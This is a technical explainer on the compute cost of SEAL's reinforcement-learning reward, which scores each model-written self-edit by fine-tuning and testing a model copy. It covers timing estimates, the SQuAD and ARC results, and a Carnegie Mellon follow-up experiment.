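# The compute cost of rewarding self-edits by fine-tuning and testing a model on each one

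## What is a self-edit, and why does scoring one require a fine-tune?

A large language model is a neural network that stores information in its weights, the billions of numbers set during its original training. The weights normally stay fixed after that training. If a user pastes a document into a conversation, the model can answer questions about it, but none of it carries over to the next conversation. Making new information last requires changing the weights. The usual way to do this is fine-tuning, a further and much shorter round of training on a small set of chosen texts.

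People normally choose the texts used to fine-tune a model. In SEAL, a method that Zweiger, Pari and colleagues developed at MIT and described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), the model does this instead. It reads a new input and writes a self-edit, which is text that specifies how to update the model's weights. A self-edit contains training data and, optionally, training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Ordinary software then runs the fine-tune that the self-edit describes.

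MIT EECS's plain-language account, *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, compares self-edits to the study sheets that students write from their lecture notes. The comparison is good but imperfect, because a student can usually tell something about a study sheet's quality by rereading it, whereas SEAL judges a self-edit only by training a model on it and then testing that model.

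Self-edits need testing because a model that hasn't been trained to write them produces ones of very uneven quality. SEAL therefore adds reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. The reward is the model's performance on a task after training on the self-edit. Nearly all of the method's compute goes to this reward, because each self-edit requires its own fine-tune and test.

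### One passage, start to finish

The main SEAL experiment uses Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, and SQuAD, a 2016 Stanford reading-comprehension dataset with over 100,000 question-and-answer pairs about Wikipedia articles. They suit the experiment because Qwen can reliably answer SQuAD questions only when it is given the passage.

In an invented example, a model receives a passage about a bridge that opened in 1932, after eight years of work, and replaced a ferry. The model is asked to list the passage's direct or indirect implications. Its list, called a self-edit, might say that construction began around 1924 and that people crossed the river by boat before 1932. The model picks its words with some randomness, so the same request produces a different list each time. SEAL generates five candidate self-edits per passage.

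To score each candidate, the software splits the list at its line breaks, so that each implication becomes a short training document, and adds the passage itself. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on these documents, going over them ten times. It then asks the copy the SQuAD questions about that passage, typically about five, without showing it the passage. GPT-4.1, a larger model from OpenAI, marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. The result of the run is the share of correct answers. Because chance affects each run, SEAL runs the fine-tune and test three times with different random seeds and averages the results to get the candidate's full score. Every run starts from the unedited weights, so that its result doesn't include what the model learned in an earlier run.

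Fine-tuning and testing the model on one self-edit is the inner loop. The outer loop is the reinforcement learning that uses the scores to make the model write better self-edits.

The copy is lighter than the word suggests. SEAL uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, the adapter. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction to it:

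W′ = W + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and a fixed scaling factor is left out. The number r is the rank, which sets the adapter's size. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix and a rank of 32, the rank chosen for SEAL's SQuAD experiments, the adapter has 256,000 numbers to train, while the full matrix has 16 million. The Decoder fairly describes the result as quick, lightweight updates that avoid retraining the entire model. But a LoRA fine-tune still has to pass the training text forwards through the whole network, and the error signal back through it, before the adapter can change.

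### Why reading the self-edit is not enough

Write θ for the model's current weights, C for the input (here the passage), τ for the test (here the questions and their reference answers) and SE for the self-edit. The inner loop performs the update

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on given texts. The reward r(SE, τ, θ) measures how the model with weights θ′ does on τ. The outer loop looks for weights that make the expected reward as large as possible:

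maximise over θ: E₍C,τ₎ E_SE [ r(SE, τ, θ) ]

The first average runs over passages with their tests, the second over the self-edits that the model would write for each passage.

The reward r depends on how well the fine-tuned model θ′ answers the questions, and the self-edit enters the formula only as training data. Scoring a self-edit therefore requires running the fine-tune first. An accurate, well-written list of implications can still fail to improve the model's answers, either because the model already knew those facts or because ten passes over them don't train it to use them when answering the questions.

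SEAL's experiments give good reason to doubt that you can judge a self-edit by reading it. Fine-tuning on the original passage alone raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%, even though the passage contains the answer to every test question. Few people would have guessed from the texts how self-edits from different prompts would rank. Before any reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on questions and answers, the format of the test, gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for plain implications and 49.4% for the passage rewritten in a few different ways.

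The reward also depends on θ, the weights at the time of the test. The same self-edit can help a model that lacks a fact but not one that already has it. Because the outer loop keeps changing the weights, an earlier score may no longer be accurate.

Most of deep learning works by computing how a small change in each weight would change the final result, then adjusting the weights accordingly. SEAL can't do this with its reward, because the current weights affect the reward through a sampled text, a complete training run and a set of yes-or-no marks. Instead of differentiating through these steps, SEAL treats each reward as a fixed number attached to a piece of text.

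*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a later project on the same problem, also clones the current model for each self-edit, fine-tunes the clone with LoRA and measures its accuracy on the passage's SQuAD questions. It gives the same reason for not optimising the reward directly: the reward depends on the edited model's weights and is not differentiable with respect to the current model's weights.

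Rewards in other reinforcement learning for language models take far less compute. When developers train a chatbot on human preferences, they first train a preference model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The preference model then scores each new answer in a single forward pass. For mathematics problems with known solutions, the reward can take even less compute, since a few lines of code can check whether the final answer matches a pattern. Both methods score the output directly. A SEAL reward requires fine-tuning a model on the self-edit and then testing it, which VentureBeat says takes 30 to 45 seconds per self-edit.

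SEAL also needs a task to test the model on after fine-tuning. Each SQuAD passage comes with questions and reference answers, unlike most text. Pari told VentureBeat that SEAL can train on any downstream task with a computable reward, which is true, but someone still has to supply that task.

### From scores to better self-edits

The outer loop then uses these scores to train the model to write better self-edits. Zweiger and colleagues tried two standard algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how much the model can change in one update, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each output with the average of others for the same input. They found training unstable with both and settled on a simpler method, ReST-EM.

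ReST-EM alternates between two steps. In the first, the model writes several candidates for each input and the inner loop scores them. In the second, the software discards the low-scoring candidates and fine-tunes the model on the rest, which makes it more likely to write similar ones. The Decoder likens the algorithm to a filter, which describes most of its mechanism. "EM" stands for expectation–maximisation, an older statistical procedure that also alternates between two steps.

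In its textbook form the reward is binary: r = 1 if training on the self-edit improves the model's performance on τ, and r = 0 otherwise. The mathematics then becomes very simple. For N inputs with M candidates each, the direction in which to move the weights is approximately

(1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ ∇ log p(SEᵢⱼ | Cᵢ)

where p(SEᵢⱼ | Cᵢ) is the probability that the current model writes candidate j for input i. A candidate with r = 0 drops out of the sum. A candidate with r = 1 contributes exactly what it would contribute to ordinary fine-tuning on that text. So "reinforce the good ones" and "fine-tune on the good ones" come to the same thing, provided one accepts the approximation that r is a constant.

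The SQuAD runs depart slightly from the standard method. For each passage, the researchers kept the highest-scoring of the five candidates, whatever its score, so even a passage where no candidate helped would still contribute its least bad one. In practice, the score was used to rank the five texts, and its absolute value mattered less.

This scheme has two fine-tunes, which are easy to confuse. The inner loop trains a temporary copy of the model on the contents of a self-edit, so that the copy learns about the bridge. The outer loop trains the lasting model on pairs of a request and a winning self-edit, so that it learns to write useful implications of any passage. MIT EECS blurs this distinction slightly when it describes a model that memorises its best study sheet. During reinforcement learning, the winning sheets serve as examples of good note-taking. Afterwards, the model can write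 one self-edit for a new passage and train on it directly, without the compute-heavy scoring used to choose between candidates during training.

### The puzzle task

SEAL's second experiment shows that a self-edit can be very different from prose. It uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids that demonstrate a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. An existing technique, test-time training, fine-tunes a model on a puzzle's demonstration pairs and altered versions of them before the model attempts the answer. Its success depends heavily on the settings.

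The self-edit here is a set of training settings. The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, switches on or off four kinds of data augmentation, which produce extra training examples from the demonstrations. It also chooses whether the training counts errors on all of the text or only on the output grid, and it picks a learning rate and a number of passes over the data. The software then fine-tunes a copy of the model with these settings. The reward is 1 if the copy produces the correct grid for a held-out example, and 0 if not. The settings alone give a reader almost no basis for judging the self-edit, so the case for running the fine-tune is, if anything, clearer than with SQuAD.

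### What the compute buys

The usual headline is that SEAL raised SQuAD accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0%, and success on a set of ARC puzzles from 20% to 72.5%. Both pairs of numbers are right, but they measure different things. The SQuAD results from the first version of the paper, released in June 2025, look like this:

| Training given to Qwen2.5-7B | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
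|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and its own implications, no reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL, after two rounds of reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 43.8% |

A model trained on the passage alone scores 33.5%. Letting the model write implications to train on, without reinforcement learning, raises the score to 39.7%. The compute-heavy reinforcement learning loop adds another 7.3 points, for a score of 47.0%. VentureBeat reports the move from 33.5% to 47.0% as the outcome of two rounds of reinforcement learning, so a reader could easily credit the loop with all 13.5 points.

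More impressively, a seven-billion-weight model learned to write training material for itself that worked about as well as material from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. It learned this from the inner-loop scores alone.

When the researchers asked for "a long list" of implications instead of "a list", accuracy without any reinforcement learning was 49.3%. Adding that one word raised accuracy more than two rounds of the loop had under the original wording, although longer lists also give the inner loop more text to train on. The loop still helped with better requests, taking the rewriting version from 49.4% to 55.6%. The paper reports a gain of roughly 6 to 11 points for every wording, but the two rounds added only 2.5 points for the long list. The loop therefore appears to improve accuracy, but by an amount that depends a good deal on how the original request was worded.

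The ARC percentages are shares of a small number of self-edits. The test used eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so 72.5% means 29 successes out of 40, and 20% means 8. The researchers had also picked puzzles that the best hand-made settings could solve, so those settings scored 100%. Prompting the model with the demonstrations, without fine-tuning, scored 0%. The experiment shows that the loop can teach a small model to choose workable training settings where they exist, but it provides little evidence about ARC as a whole.

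Anyone quoting SEAL's results also has to check which version of the paper they come from. VentureBeat's article on the longer September 2025 revision gives the same headline numbers for both tasks, but the 200-passage results seem to have changed. In the June version, SEAL scored 43.8% and the GPT-4.1 material scored 39.4%. SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)*, a secondary summary from October 2025, gives 58.2% and 59.4%. If those are the revised figures, both methods do much better than the first version suggested, and SEAL now scores slightly below the GPT-4.1 material in that setting.

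## What does one score cost, and where does the time go?

The time that a round of SEAL's reinforcement learning takes depends on how many inner loops it contains and how long each one lasts. Let N be the number of inputs, M the number of candidates per input and S the number of repeats per candidate. The time for a round is then

T = N × M × S × (t_train + t_test + t_overhead)

The bracket is the time for one inner loop, made up of the fine-tune, the test, and overhead such as resetting the adapter or waiting for an answer to be graded. The formula leaves out writing the candidates and running the outer-loop fine-tune, which each happen only once per round.

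For SQuAD, Zweiger and colleagues used 50 passages per round, five candidates per passage and three repeats per candidate, which makes 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 inner loops. They report that this takes about six hours on two H100s. The H100 is a graphics processor (GPU) that Nvidia makes for data centres. Six hours is 21,600 seconds, so on average one inner loop takes

21,600 / 750 = 28.8 seconds

by the clock. With two GPUs in use, that is 57.6 GPU-seconds. A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so a round costs 12 GPU-hours and the two rounds behind SEAL's main result cost 24.

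A full score requires three runs and takes about 86 seconds of wall-clock time, or just under three GPU-minutes. Since only one candidate in five survives, each example that reaches the outer loop takes fifteen inner loops and 14.4 GPU-minutes.

The outer loop's own training uses very little of this compute. It goes over the 50 winning self-edits twice in batches of ten, for a total of ten training steps. In the inner loop, a self-edit that splits into twenty short documents needs 200 steps, because training makes ten passes over the documents, one document at a time. If that length were typical, a round would contain 150,000 inner-loop steps and ten outer-loop steps.

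The two rounds would cost only about $72 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. But they produce just 100 training examples for the outer loop, and the price per example stays the same for larger numbers of examples.

More GPUs could shorten the six hours, though they wouldn't reduce the total GPU-hours. Within a round, every inner loop starts from the same weights and none depends on another's result, so a researcher with 20 GPUs could run many of them at once. The rounds have to run one after the other, because the candidates in round two come from the model that round one produced.

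### Checking the figure against the reported 30 to 45 seconds

Zweiger and colleagues report 30 to 45 seconds per self-edit. It isn't clear whether this covers one inner loop or all three repeats in a full score. If it covers only one, a full score takes three times as long.

The figure of about 6 hours per round fits much better if the 30 to 45 seconds covers a single inner loop rather than all three repeats. At that rate, 750 single loops take 6.3 to 9.4 hours, while 250 candidates with all three repeats included take only 2.1 to 3.1 hours. The single-loop reading fits only at its low end, where 30 seconds per loop gives 6.25 hours, which could be rounded to "about 6 hours".

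The timings suggest that both GPUs work on one inner loop at a time, perhaps with one training while the other generates answers. If each GPU ran its own loops independently, a loop would take 57.6 seconds, well above the reported range. Sharing each loop would leave each GPU idle for part of it, and the 57.6 GPU-seconds would include that idle time. This is only an inference, because the paper doesn't describe how the GPUs share the work.

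### The same sum for the puzzles

The ARC experiment had a single round, in which the model wrote 15 candidates for each of 11 puzzles. The software ran each candidate once, for at most 165 inner loops. Zweiger and colleagues report that the whole procedure took around two to three hours on one GPU.

| | SQuAD, per round | ARC, one round |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
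| Inputs × candidates × repeats | 50 × 5 × 3 | 11 × 15 × 1 |
| Inner loops | 750 | 165 |
| GPUs | 2 | 1 |
| Time by the clock | about 6 hours | 2–3 hours |
| Time per inner loop | 28.8 seconds | 44–65 seconds |
| GPU-seconds per inner loop | 57.6 | 44–65 |
| GPU-hours | 12 | 2–3 |

The ARC average is probably an underestimate. To keep the runs short, the researchers discarded any candidate whose settings called for more than 375 training steps. If the software dropped those candidates before training, there were fewer than 165 runs, and the average run took longer than the table shows. The paper also gives a range of half a minute to a few minutes for test-time training on a problem, which is consistent with an average of about a minute.

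Differences in hardware also make the comparison less exact. The six-hour SQuAD figure is for H100s, but the ARC runs used a single A100, H100 or H200. The A100 is older and slower than the other two, so a GPU-hour on ARC may involve less computation than one on SQuAD.

An inner loop takes about as many GPU-seconds on ARC as on SQuAD, which is surprising because the ARC model has roughly a seventh as many weights. Part of the reason may be that ARC loops contain more work, since the grids make long texts, the augmentations multiply them, and a run can last for hundreds of steps. The result is also consistent with much of the time going to things that depend little on model size.

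### How much of the time is arithmetic?

One way to find out where the time goes is to compare the observed time with an estimate of how long the GPU's calculations should take. The estimate below uses common rules of thumb and assumed values for text length and chip speed. None of these comes from the SEAL paper, so only the rough size of the answer can be trusted.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, nearly every weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, or about two operations. The backward pass, which sends the error signal back through the model, takes about two more. Ordinary fine-tuning needs another two to calculate how each weight should change. LoRA mostly avoids those because it keeps the original weights frozen, so it needs about four operations per weight per token, compared with six for ordinary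 fine-tuning.

Suppose that a passage and its implications come to 500 tokens, that the software goes over them ten times, and that the model has 7.6 billion weights. The fine-tune then needs

4 × 7.6 billion × 500 × 10 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations

An H100 can perform very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision normally used for this kind of training. Real training jobs reach only part of that speed. At 40% of it, the fine-tune would take about 0.4 seconds.

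The test adds little compute. If five questions and their answers total 300 tokens, the forward passes take about 5 × 10¹² operations, or 3% of the operations in the fine-tune.

The arithmetic takes well under a second of the nearly 29 seconds. Even if the text were four times as long as assumed, the fine-tune's calculations would take only about a second and a half. The 750 fine-tunes in a round total about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations. One H100 at 40% of its full speed could do that in five minutes, but the actual round used 12 GPU-hours.

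If a preference model of the same size gave the reward instead, it would read the same 500 tokens once, in a single forward pass. The inner loop goes over the text ten times, each time with a forward pass and a backward pass that take about equal computation, so it needs about 20 times as many operations. That is a substantial difference, but it is much smaller than the difference in running time between a single forward pass and the inner loop's half a minute on two GPUs. Most of the difference in time must come from how the inner loop runs rather than from how much calculation it requires.

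That conclusion applies to SQuAD and may not hold for ARC. A grid puzzle with its demonstrations can take thousands of tokens. With an assumed 3,000 tokens per step, the maximum of 375 steps and one billion weights, the same rule gives 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, about 30 times the SQuAD figure. At 40% of an H100's full speed, that would take 11 seconds, a meaningful share of a run of about a minute. Most runs probably had fewer steps than the maximum, so the share would be smaller for them.

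### What could fill the rest of a SQuAD run?

Zweiger and colleagues identify scoring as the most compute-intensive part of their training and evaluation, but they don't report how the time inside an inner loop is divided. The README published with their code has set-up instructions but no timings. The following list gives plausible causes, with rough sizes where simple arithmetic is enough to estimate them.

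The SQuAD inner loop uses a batch size of 1, so the model trains on one document at a time and updates the adapter after each one. GPUs are fast because they do many calculations at once, but a document here is often a single sentence, which requires too few calculations to use a GPU fully.

The reason is the time it takes to read the model's weights from memory. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 15 gigabytes, and the GPU reads nearly all of it in each forward pass and again in each backward pass. An H100 can read about three terabytes per second, so the two reads take around 10 milliseconds, while the calculations for a 25-token sentence take about 2. Over 200 steps, the reads alone take about two seconds, several times the 0.4 seconds estimated above.

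The software adds more time. Each training step sends the GPU a long series of separate instructions, layer by layer, and each involves so little work that the GPU may sit idle between them for much of the step. If a step took 20 milliseconds, 200 steps would take four seconds. If it took 100 milliseconds, they would take 20 seconds, and the small steps would account for most of the inner loop's time. Without a measured step time, we can't tell which estimate is closer.

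The number of steps also depends on what the model writes. Each line of a self-edit becomes its own document, so one with twice as many lines needs about twice as many steps. In an example from the paper, the self-edit becomes much longer during reinforcement learning. If that is common, scoring slows down as the model gets better at writing self-edits, and the second round takes more compute than the first.

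Switching between training and testing can add time because the two usually run in different software. SEAL generates text with vLLM, a program designed to do this quickly. After each fine-tune, the training program has to pass the new adapter to vLLM, then start a fresh one for the next fine-tune. This can be quick if both programs keep the seven-billion-weight model in memory and transfer only the adapter. It would be slow if either program reloaded the whole model each time, since reading 15 gigabytes from disk can take many seconds.

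*SFT with vLLM Downstream Evaluation* (2026), a community article about fine-tuning on a GPU with limited memory, describes a particularly laborious version of this switch. Its script pauses training, moves the model and the training state to the computer's ordinary memory, and starts a temporary vLLM server on the freed GPU to run the test. The article isn't about SEAL, whose two GPUs may well have had room for both programs at once. But it shows that switching from fine-tuning to testing can take substantial work, especially for someone repeating the experiment on smaller hardware.

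**Generating the answers.** A model must read its weights again for each token it writes. Answers to SQuAD questions are short, usually a name, a date or a phrase. At about five milliseconds per reading, a 20-token answer takes a tenth of a second. Answering five questions one after another would take half a second, and answering them together would take less. Generation is therefore unlikely to explain much of the 28.8 seconds, unless the model often keeps writing after giving the answer.

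**Grading.** GPT-4.1 marks the answers on OpenAI's computers. With about five questions per passage, a round needs around 3,750 judgements. Each judgement is only a "yes" or a "no", but each request still takes time to reach OpenAI, queue and return an answer. If the code sent the five requests one at a time and each took a second, grading would add five seconds to every inner loop. If it sent them together, or started the next fine-tune while waiting, grading might add almost nothing. The README's set-up instructions require an OpenAI key but don't show how the code sends its requests.

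The ARC runs provide a weak check on this last cause. They need no outside grader, because software can compare the model's grid with the correct one, yet they still take most of a minute each. So the inner loop can be slow even without waiting for OpenAI. But ARC runs also have longer texts and possibly more steps, which could explain why they are slow.

Small steps seem most likely to account for the largest share of the time, because they are the only listed cause that the reported settings make unavoidable. Every SQuAD run had to take its steps one document at a time, while time spent reloading a model or waiting for a grader depends on the implementation. The evidence doesn't confirm this, but adding a few timers to the code would settle the question in an afternoon.

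The time saved by faster training depends on how much of the 28.8 seconds training takes, so a method can greatly reduce the arithmetic and hardly shorten the six hours. If training takes 10 seconds, making it twice as fast saves five seconds, or about 17% of the loop, and even eliminating it would leave nearly two-thirds of the time. If training takes 25 seconds, making it twice as fast saves 43%.

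### What the 24 GPU-hours leave out

The 24 GPU-hours cover one successful training run of two rounds, and the research as a whole took much more. Zweiger and colleagues don't give a total, but they describe enough of the other experiments to allow a partial estimate.

The final test, after training, uses 200 new passages with 974 questions. In the single-passage setting, each passage needs its own fine-tune, so testing each method, including the comparison methods, takes at least 200 inner loops. The researchers also repeated the two rounds of reinforcement learning with four other wordings of the request, and tested all five wordings before training, after round one and after round two.

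| Work outside the main training run | Inner loops | GPU-hours at 57.6 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds for each of four other wordings | 6,000 | 96 |
| Testing five wordings at three stages | 3,000 | 48 |
| Testing passage-only training and GPT-4.1's material | 400 | 6.4 |

With the original 24, this comes to about 174 GPU-hours, roughly seven times as many as the main run used. The estimate assumes each test used one run per passage and every run took the average time. Two of the extra wordings ask for longer lists, so they probably took more GPU time than estimated.

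The table leaves out the search for good training settings, because the paper lists the values that the researchers considered but not how many combinations they tried. For single passages there were two ranks, two scaling factors, five learning rates, five numbers of passes over the data and two batch sizes, which makes 200 combinations. Trying each one on just ten passages would take 2,000 inner loops, or 32 GPU-hours at the average time per loop, which is more than the main run took. The 200-passage setting had its own list of 240 combinations, and each trial required a much longer fine-tune. Researchers often try only some of the combinations on such a list, so the search could have used far less compute.

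The compute for several other experiments is even harder to estimate. The abandoned PPO and GRPO runs used the same kind of reward. The researchers mention diminishing returns after the second round, which implies that they ran at least one more round, and each round takes about 12 GPU-hours. They also tested how well a model keeps earlier knowledge through a series of self-edits, retesting it on all the previous passages after every update.

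The two to three hours for ARC don't include the final comparison. SEAL's 40 test runs take about 30 to 45 minutes in total at the average time per run, and testing the model without reinforcement learning takes another 40 runs. Selecting the solvable puzzles probably took compute too, since checking whether a puzzle qualifies requires running test-time training on it, unless someone has already done so.

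These totals exclude GPT-4.1's computing because OpenAI runs the model on its own hardware and charges for requests instead of GPU-hours. Each request is short, but the main run alone makes about 7,500, and the final tests add 974 for each method in the single-passage comparison.

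## How does the cost limit batch size and the tasks that can be tried?

Each SEAL batch of 50 passages covers about 1/400 of SQuAD, whose 100,000 or so questions come from roughly 20,000 passages, at about five questions per passage. Scoring five candidate self-edits three times each for every passage would take about 4,800 GPU-hours, or 100 days on the two H100s that the researchers used.

Cost isn't the only reason that self-edit experiments are small, however. Some of SEAL's limits have other causes, and more compute wouldn't remove them.

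### Which limits come from cost?

The limits imposed by compute are clearest in the ARC experiment. Zweiger and colleagues say they used only 15 candidates per puzzle and at most 375 training steps per candidate because each fine-tune took so long. They also limited the steps to encourage efficient adaptation.

The step limit also affects which settings the model can learn to choose. The number of steps is the number of training examples times the number of passes over them, divided by the batch size. At a batch size of 2, which the best hand-made settings used, 375 steps allow two passes over 375 examples or five passes over 150. A self-edit that uses every kind of augmentation and many passes could easily exceed the limit. The outer loop treats a self-edit discarded for this reason like a failed one, so the model never learns to choose such settings, even if they would have solved the puzzle.

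Zweiger and colleagues also connect two of their SQuAD choices to compute. They used LoRA because the method makes many updates with little data in each. They also specified the format of the self-edits in the prompt, but say that with enough compute, a model might find the best format itself. Fixing the format in advance could limit performance substantially, since rewrites did much better than implications.

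The researchers used few puzzles for a different reason. Most ARC puzzles are too hard for a one-billion-weight model with no ARC training, so they chose 11 solvable ones for training and 8 for testing. If the model can't solve a puzzle with any settings, every candidate gets a reward of 0 and the outer loop gets no training signal from that puzzle. The researchers also argue that they didn't need many puzzles, because earlier work had used the same settings for every puzzle.

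The paper gives no reason for using 50 passages and five candidates on SQuAD, though cost is a plausible one. The method also needs a test for every passage, which separately limits the tasks that can be tried. The paper suggests that the model could write its own questions while it can still see the passage. That would remove the need for human-written questions, but every self-edit would still require its own fine-tune.

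### The Carnegie Mellon experiment

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, a January 2026 project by Alistair Cheong and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, is more explicit about limits on time and money. The researchers reused SEAL's 50 training passages "to keep iteration time manageable". They worked with one passage at a time, partly to save time and partly because they thought this was the most direct test of the skill. They also replaced GPT-4.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, to reduce grading costs.

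The project asks whether a model can write better instructions for its self-edits than people can. Cheong and colleagues call these instructions templates, and they compared four conditions, all starting from Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on:

- "Implications" uses SEAL's main template.
- "Rewrite" uses SEAL's rewriting template, its strongest.
- "No Archive" has the model write its own templates, including settings such as the adapter's rank and learning rate.
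- "With Archive" does the same, but first shows the model the two best and two worst templates so far, with their accuracies. The archive starts with four templates based on SEAL's results.

Cheong and colleagues scored 15 self-edits per passage in each condition, or 750 per round. They ran one fine-tune per self-edit and tested each resulting model three times, whereas SEAL used 750 fine-tunes to score 250 self-edits, three for each. Cheong and colleagues could therefore compare three times as many self-edits with the same number of fine-tunes, but a single lucky or unlucky fine-tune had more influence on a self-edit's score. At five questions per passage, they also needed about 11,250 graded answers per round, compared with SEAL's 3,750, which helps explain why they wanted a cheaper grader.

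The experiment needed about 19,000 fine-tunes across the four conditions, including those for validation. At SEAL's average time per inner loop, these would take roughly 300 GPU-hours.

The validation test used one self-edit for each of 200 other passages. The table shows the share of questions that the fine-tuned models answered correctly.

| Outer-loop rounds completed | "Implications" | "Rewrite" | "No Archive" | "With Archive" |
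|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 46.9% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 36.5% |

Most of these figures have a 95% confidence interval of about three points either way. The intervals reflect differences between passages, so they don't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the whole training run.

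The archive condition began at 4.4% because its first validation template set the learning rate too high, which badly damaged the fine-tuned models. Two of its training templates set even higher rates. They entered the archive as the worst examples, and the model then moved to safer settings. The archive condition's accuracy peaked at 45.1% after two rounds, about the same as "Rewrite" at that point, but "Rewrite" had scored 50.3% before any reinforcement learning.

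Without the archive, the model settled on metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes, and accuracy stayed below 30%. One of its templates suggested comparing a concept to a gear in a machine, which is unlikely to help with remembering the names and dates that many SQuAD questions ask for.

The model's templates became more alike both with and without the archive. The similarity of the five templates' wording, where 1 means identical, rose from 0.81 to 0.98 with the archive and from 0.79 to about 0.92 without it. With the archive, the templates' training settings also became identical. By then, the researchers were running hundreds of fine-tunes per round to compare templates that barely differed, so the model could learn little from the scores about which kind of template works best.

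### Would more compute have helped?

In VentureBeat's *Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL*, Pari notes that a few reinforcement learning steps improved SEAL's performance and hopes that more compute would improve it further. But in the "Rewrite" results from Carnegie Mellon, four rounds of training took 3,000 fine-tunes and lowered validation accuracy by 9.6 points, so more compute won't necessarily help.

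The outer loop also reduced accuracy on the 50 training passages from 49.6% to 43.3%, although it was meant to improve it. If the model had merely become too specialised to those passages, its accuracy on them should have risen.

Cheong and colleagues found that the rewrites became shorter over the rounds. They suggest that a longer rewrite covers more of the passage but has more chances to change a fact by mistake. Selection might then favour short, safe rewrites until the model leaves out too much. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't count factual errors.

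SEAL's own "Rewrite" results rose instead, from 49.4% to 55.6% over two rounds. The two experiments started at almost the same accuracy, but they differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. The table shows the sizes of both experiments and of SEAL's ARC experiment.

| | SEAL, SQuAD | SEAL, ARC | Carnegie Mellon, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
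| Inputs per round | 50 | 11 | 50 |
| Candidates per input | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Fine-tunes per candidate | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Rounds | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Candidates kept per input | 1 | All that succeed within the step limit | Up to 2 |
| Original passage added to the self-edit | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| Grader | GPT-4.1 | Software | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Hardware | Two H100s or H200s | One A100, H100 or H200 | Type not given |

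A likely cause is the missing passage, which Cheong and colleagues left out so that any improvement would come from the text that the model wrote. The passage may have kept SEAL's training stable by giving the model the correct facts alongside its own versions of them. The models also differed in prior training as well as size. SEAL started from a base model, whereas Qwen3-8B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. The Carnegie Mellon team also reused training settings that SEAL's researchers had tuned for Qwen2.5. Keeping two winners per passage might have made each outer-loop update too strong.

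The change of grader makes it harder to compare accuracy between the two projects, and Cheong and colleagues didn't check how closely the graders agree. The change is unlikely to explain the decline, though, because the same grader marked every round.

A simple next experiment would repeat the four "Rewrite" rounds with the original passage added back. Scoring would take about 48 GPU-hours at SEAL's speed. If accuracy still fell, the missing passage couldn't be the main cause of the drop.

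SEAL's results also give limited support for running more rounds. Zweiger and colleagues trained with five wordings of the request. In the second round, accuracy rose by 3.3 and 5.9 points for the two wordings that were still below 45%. It changed by no more than 0.6 points for the other three, which were already above 50%. With 974 test questions, changes that small could easily be due to chance.

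Extra compute could be used for more passages instead of more rounds. The Carnegie Mellon experiment tested more rounds and more candidates but kept the same small training set, so it provides little evidence on whether a wider range of passages would help. Cheong and colleagues suggest that a larger search budget might stop the decline.

Research on ordinary reinforcement learning gives some indirect evidence that variety matters. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that gains from training on more real coding problems levelled off early, as the model's outputs became less varied. Adding 20,000 synthetic problems to 25,000 real ones improved results in both coding and mathematics. Those experiments didn't involve self-edits, so they don't show that more varied passages would improve SEAL, but they suggest that someone with a larger compute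 budget should try adding variety before adding rounds.

### How do other systems get their rewards?

*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) calls direct reinforcement learning on data generators "computationally prohibitive" because a full training run and test produce only one reward. If a self-edit contains twenty statements, one can't tell from a single score which of them helped. Faster GPUs would shorten the run but wouldn't make the score more informative. The paper proposes a different method for differentiable targets, where one can calculate how small changes in the trained model would affect the target.

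SynPro, the system in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), trains a model to write extra pretraining text from existing documents. It rewards the text for quality, faithfulness to the source and "data influence", which favours material the current model hasn't yet learned. It updates the text-writing model only when the pretrained model stops improving.

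Two tutoring systems reward teaching without fine-tuning the student. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) bases the tutor's reward on how much the student learns, where the student is a language model with fixed weights. *Sherpa* (2026) compares a student model's performance on a problem with and without a prior tutoring conversation. The student can still see the conversation while solving the problem.

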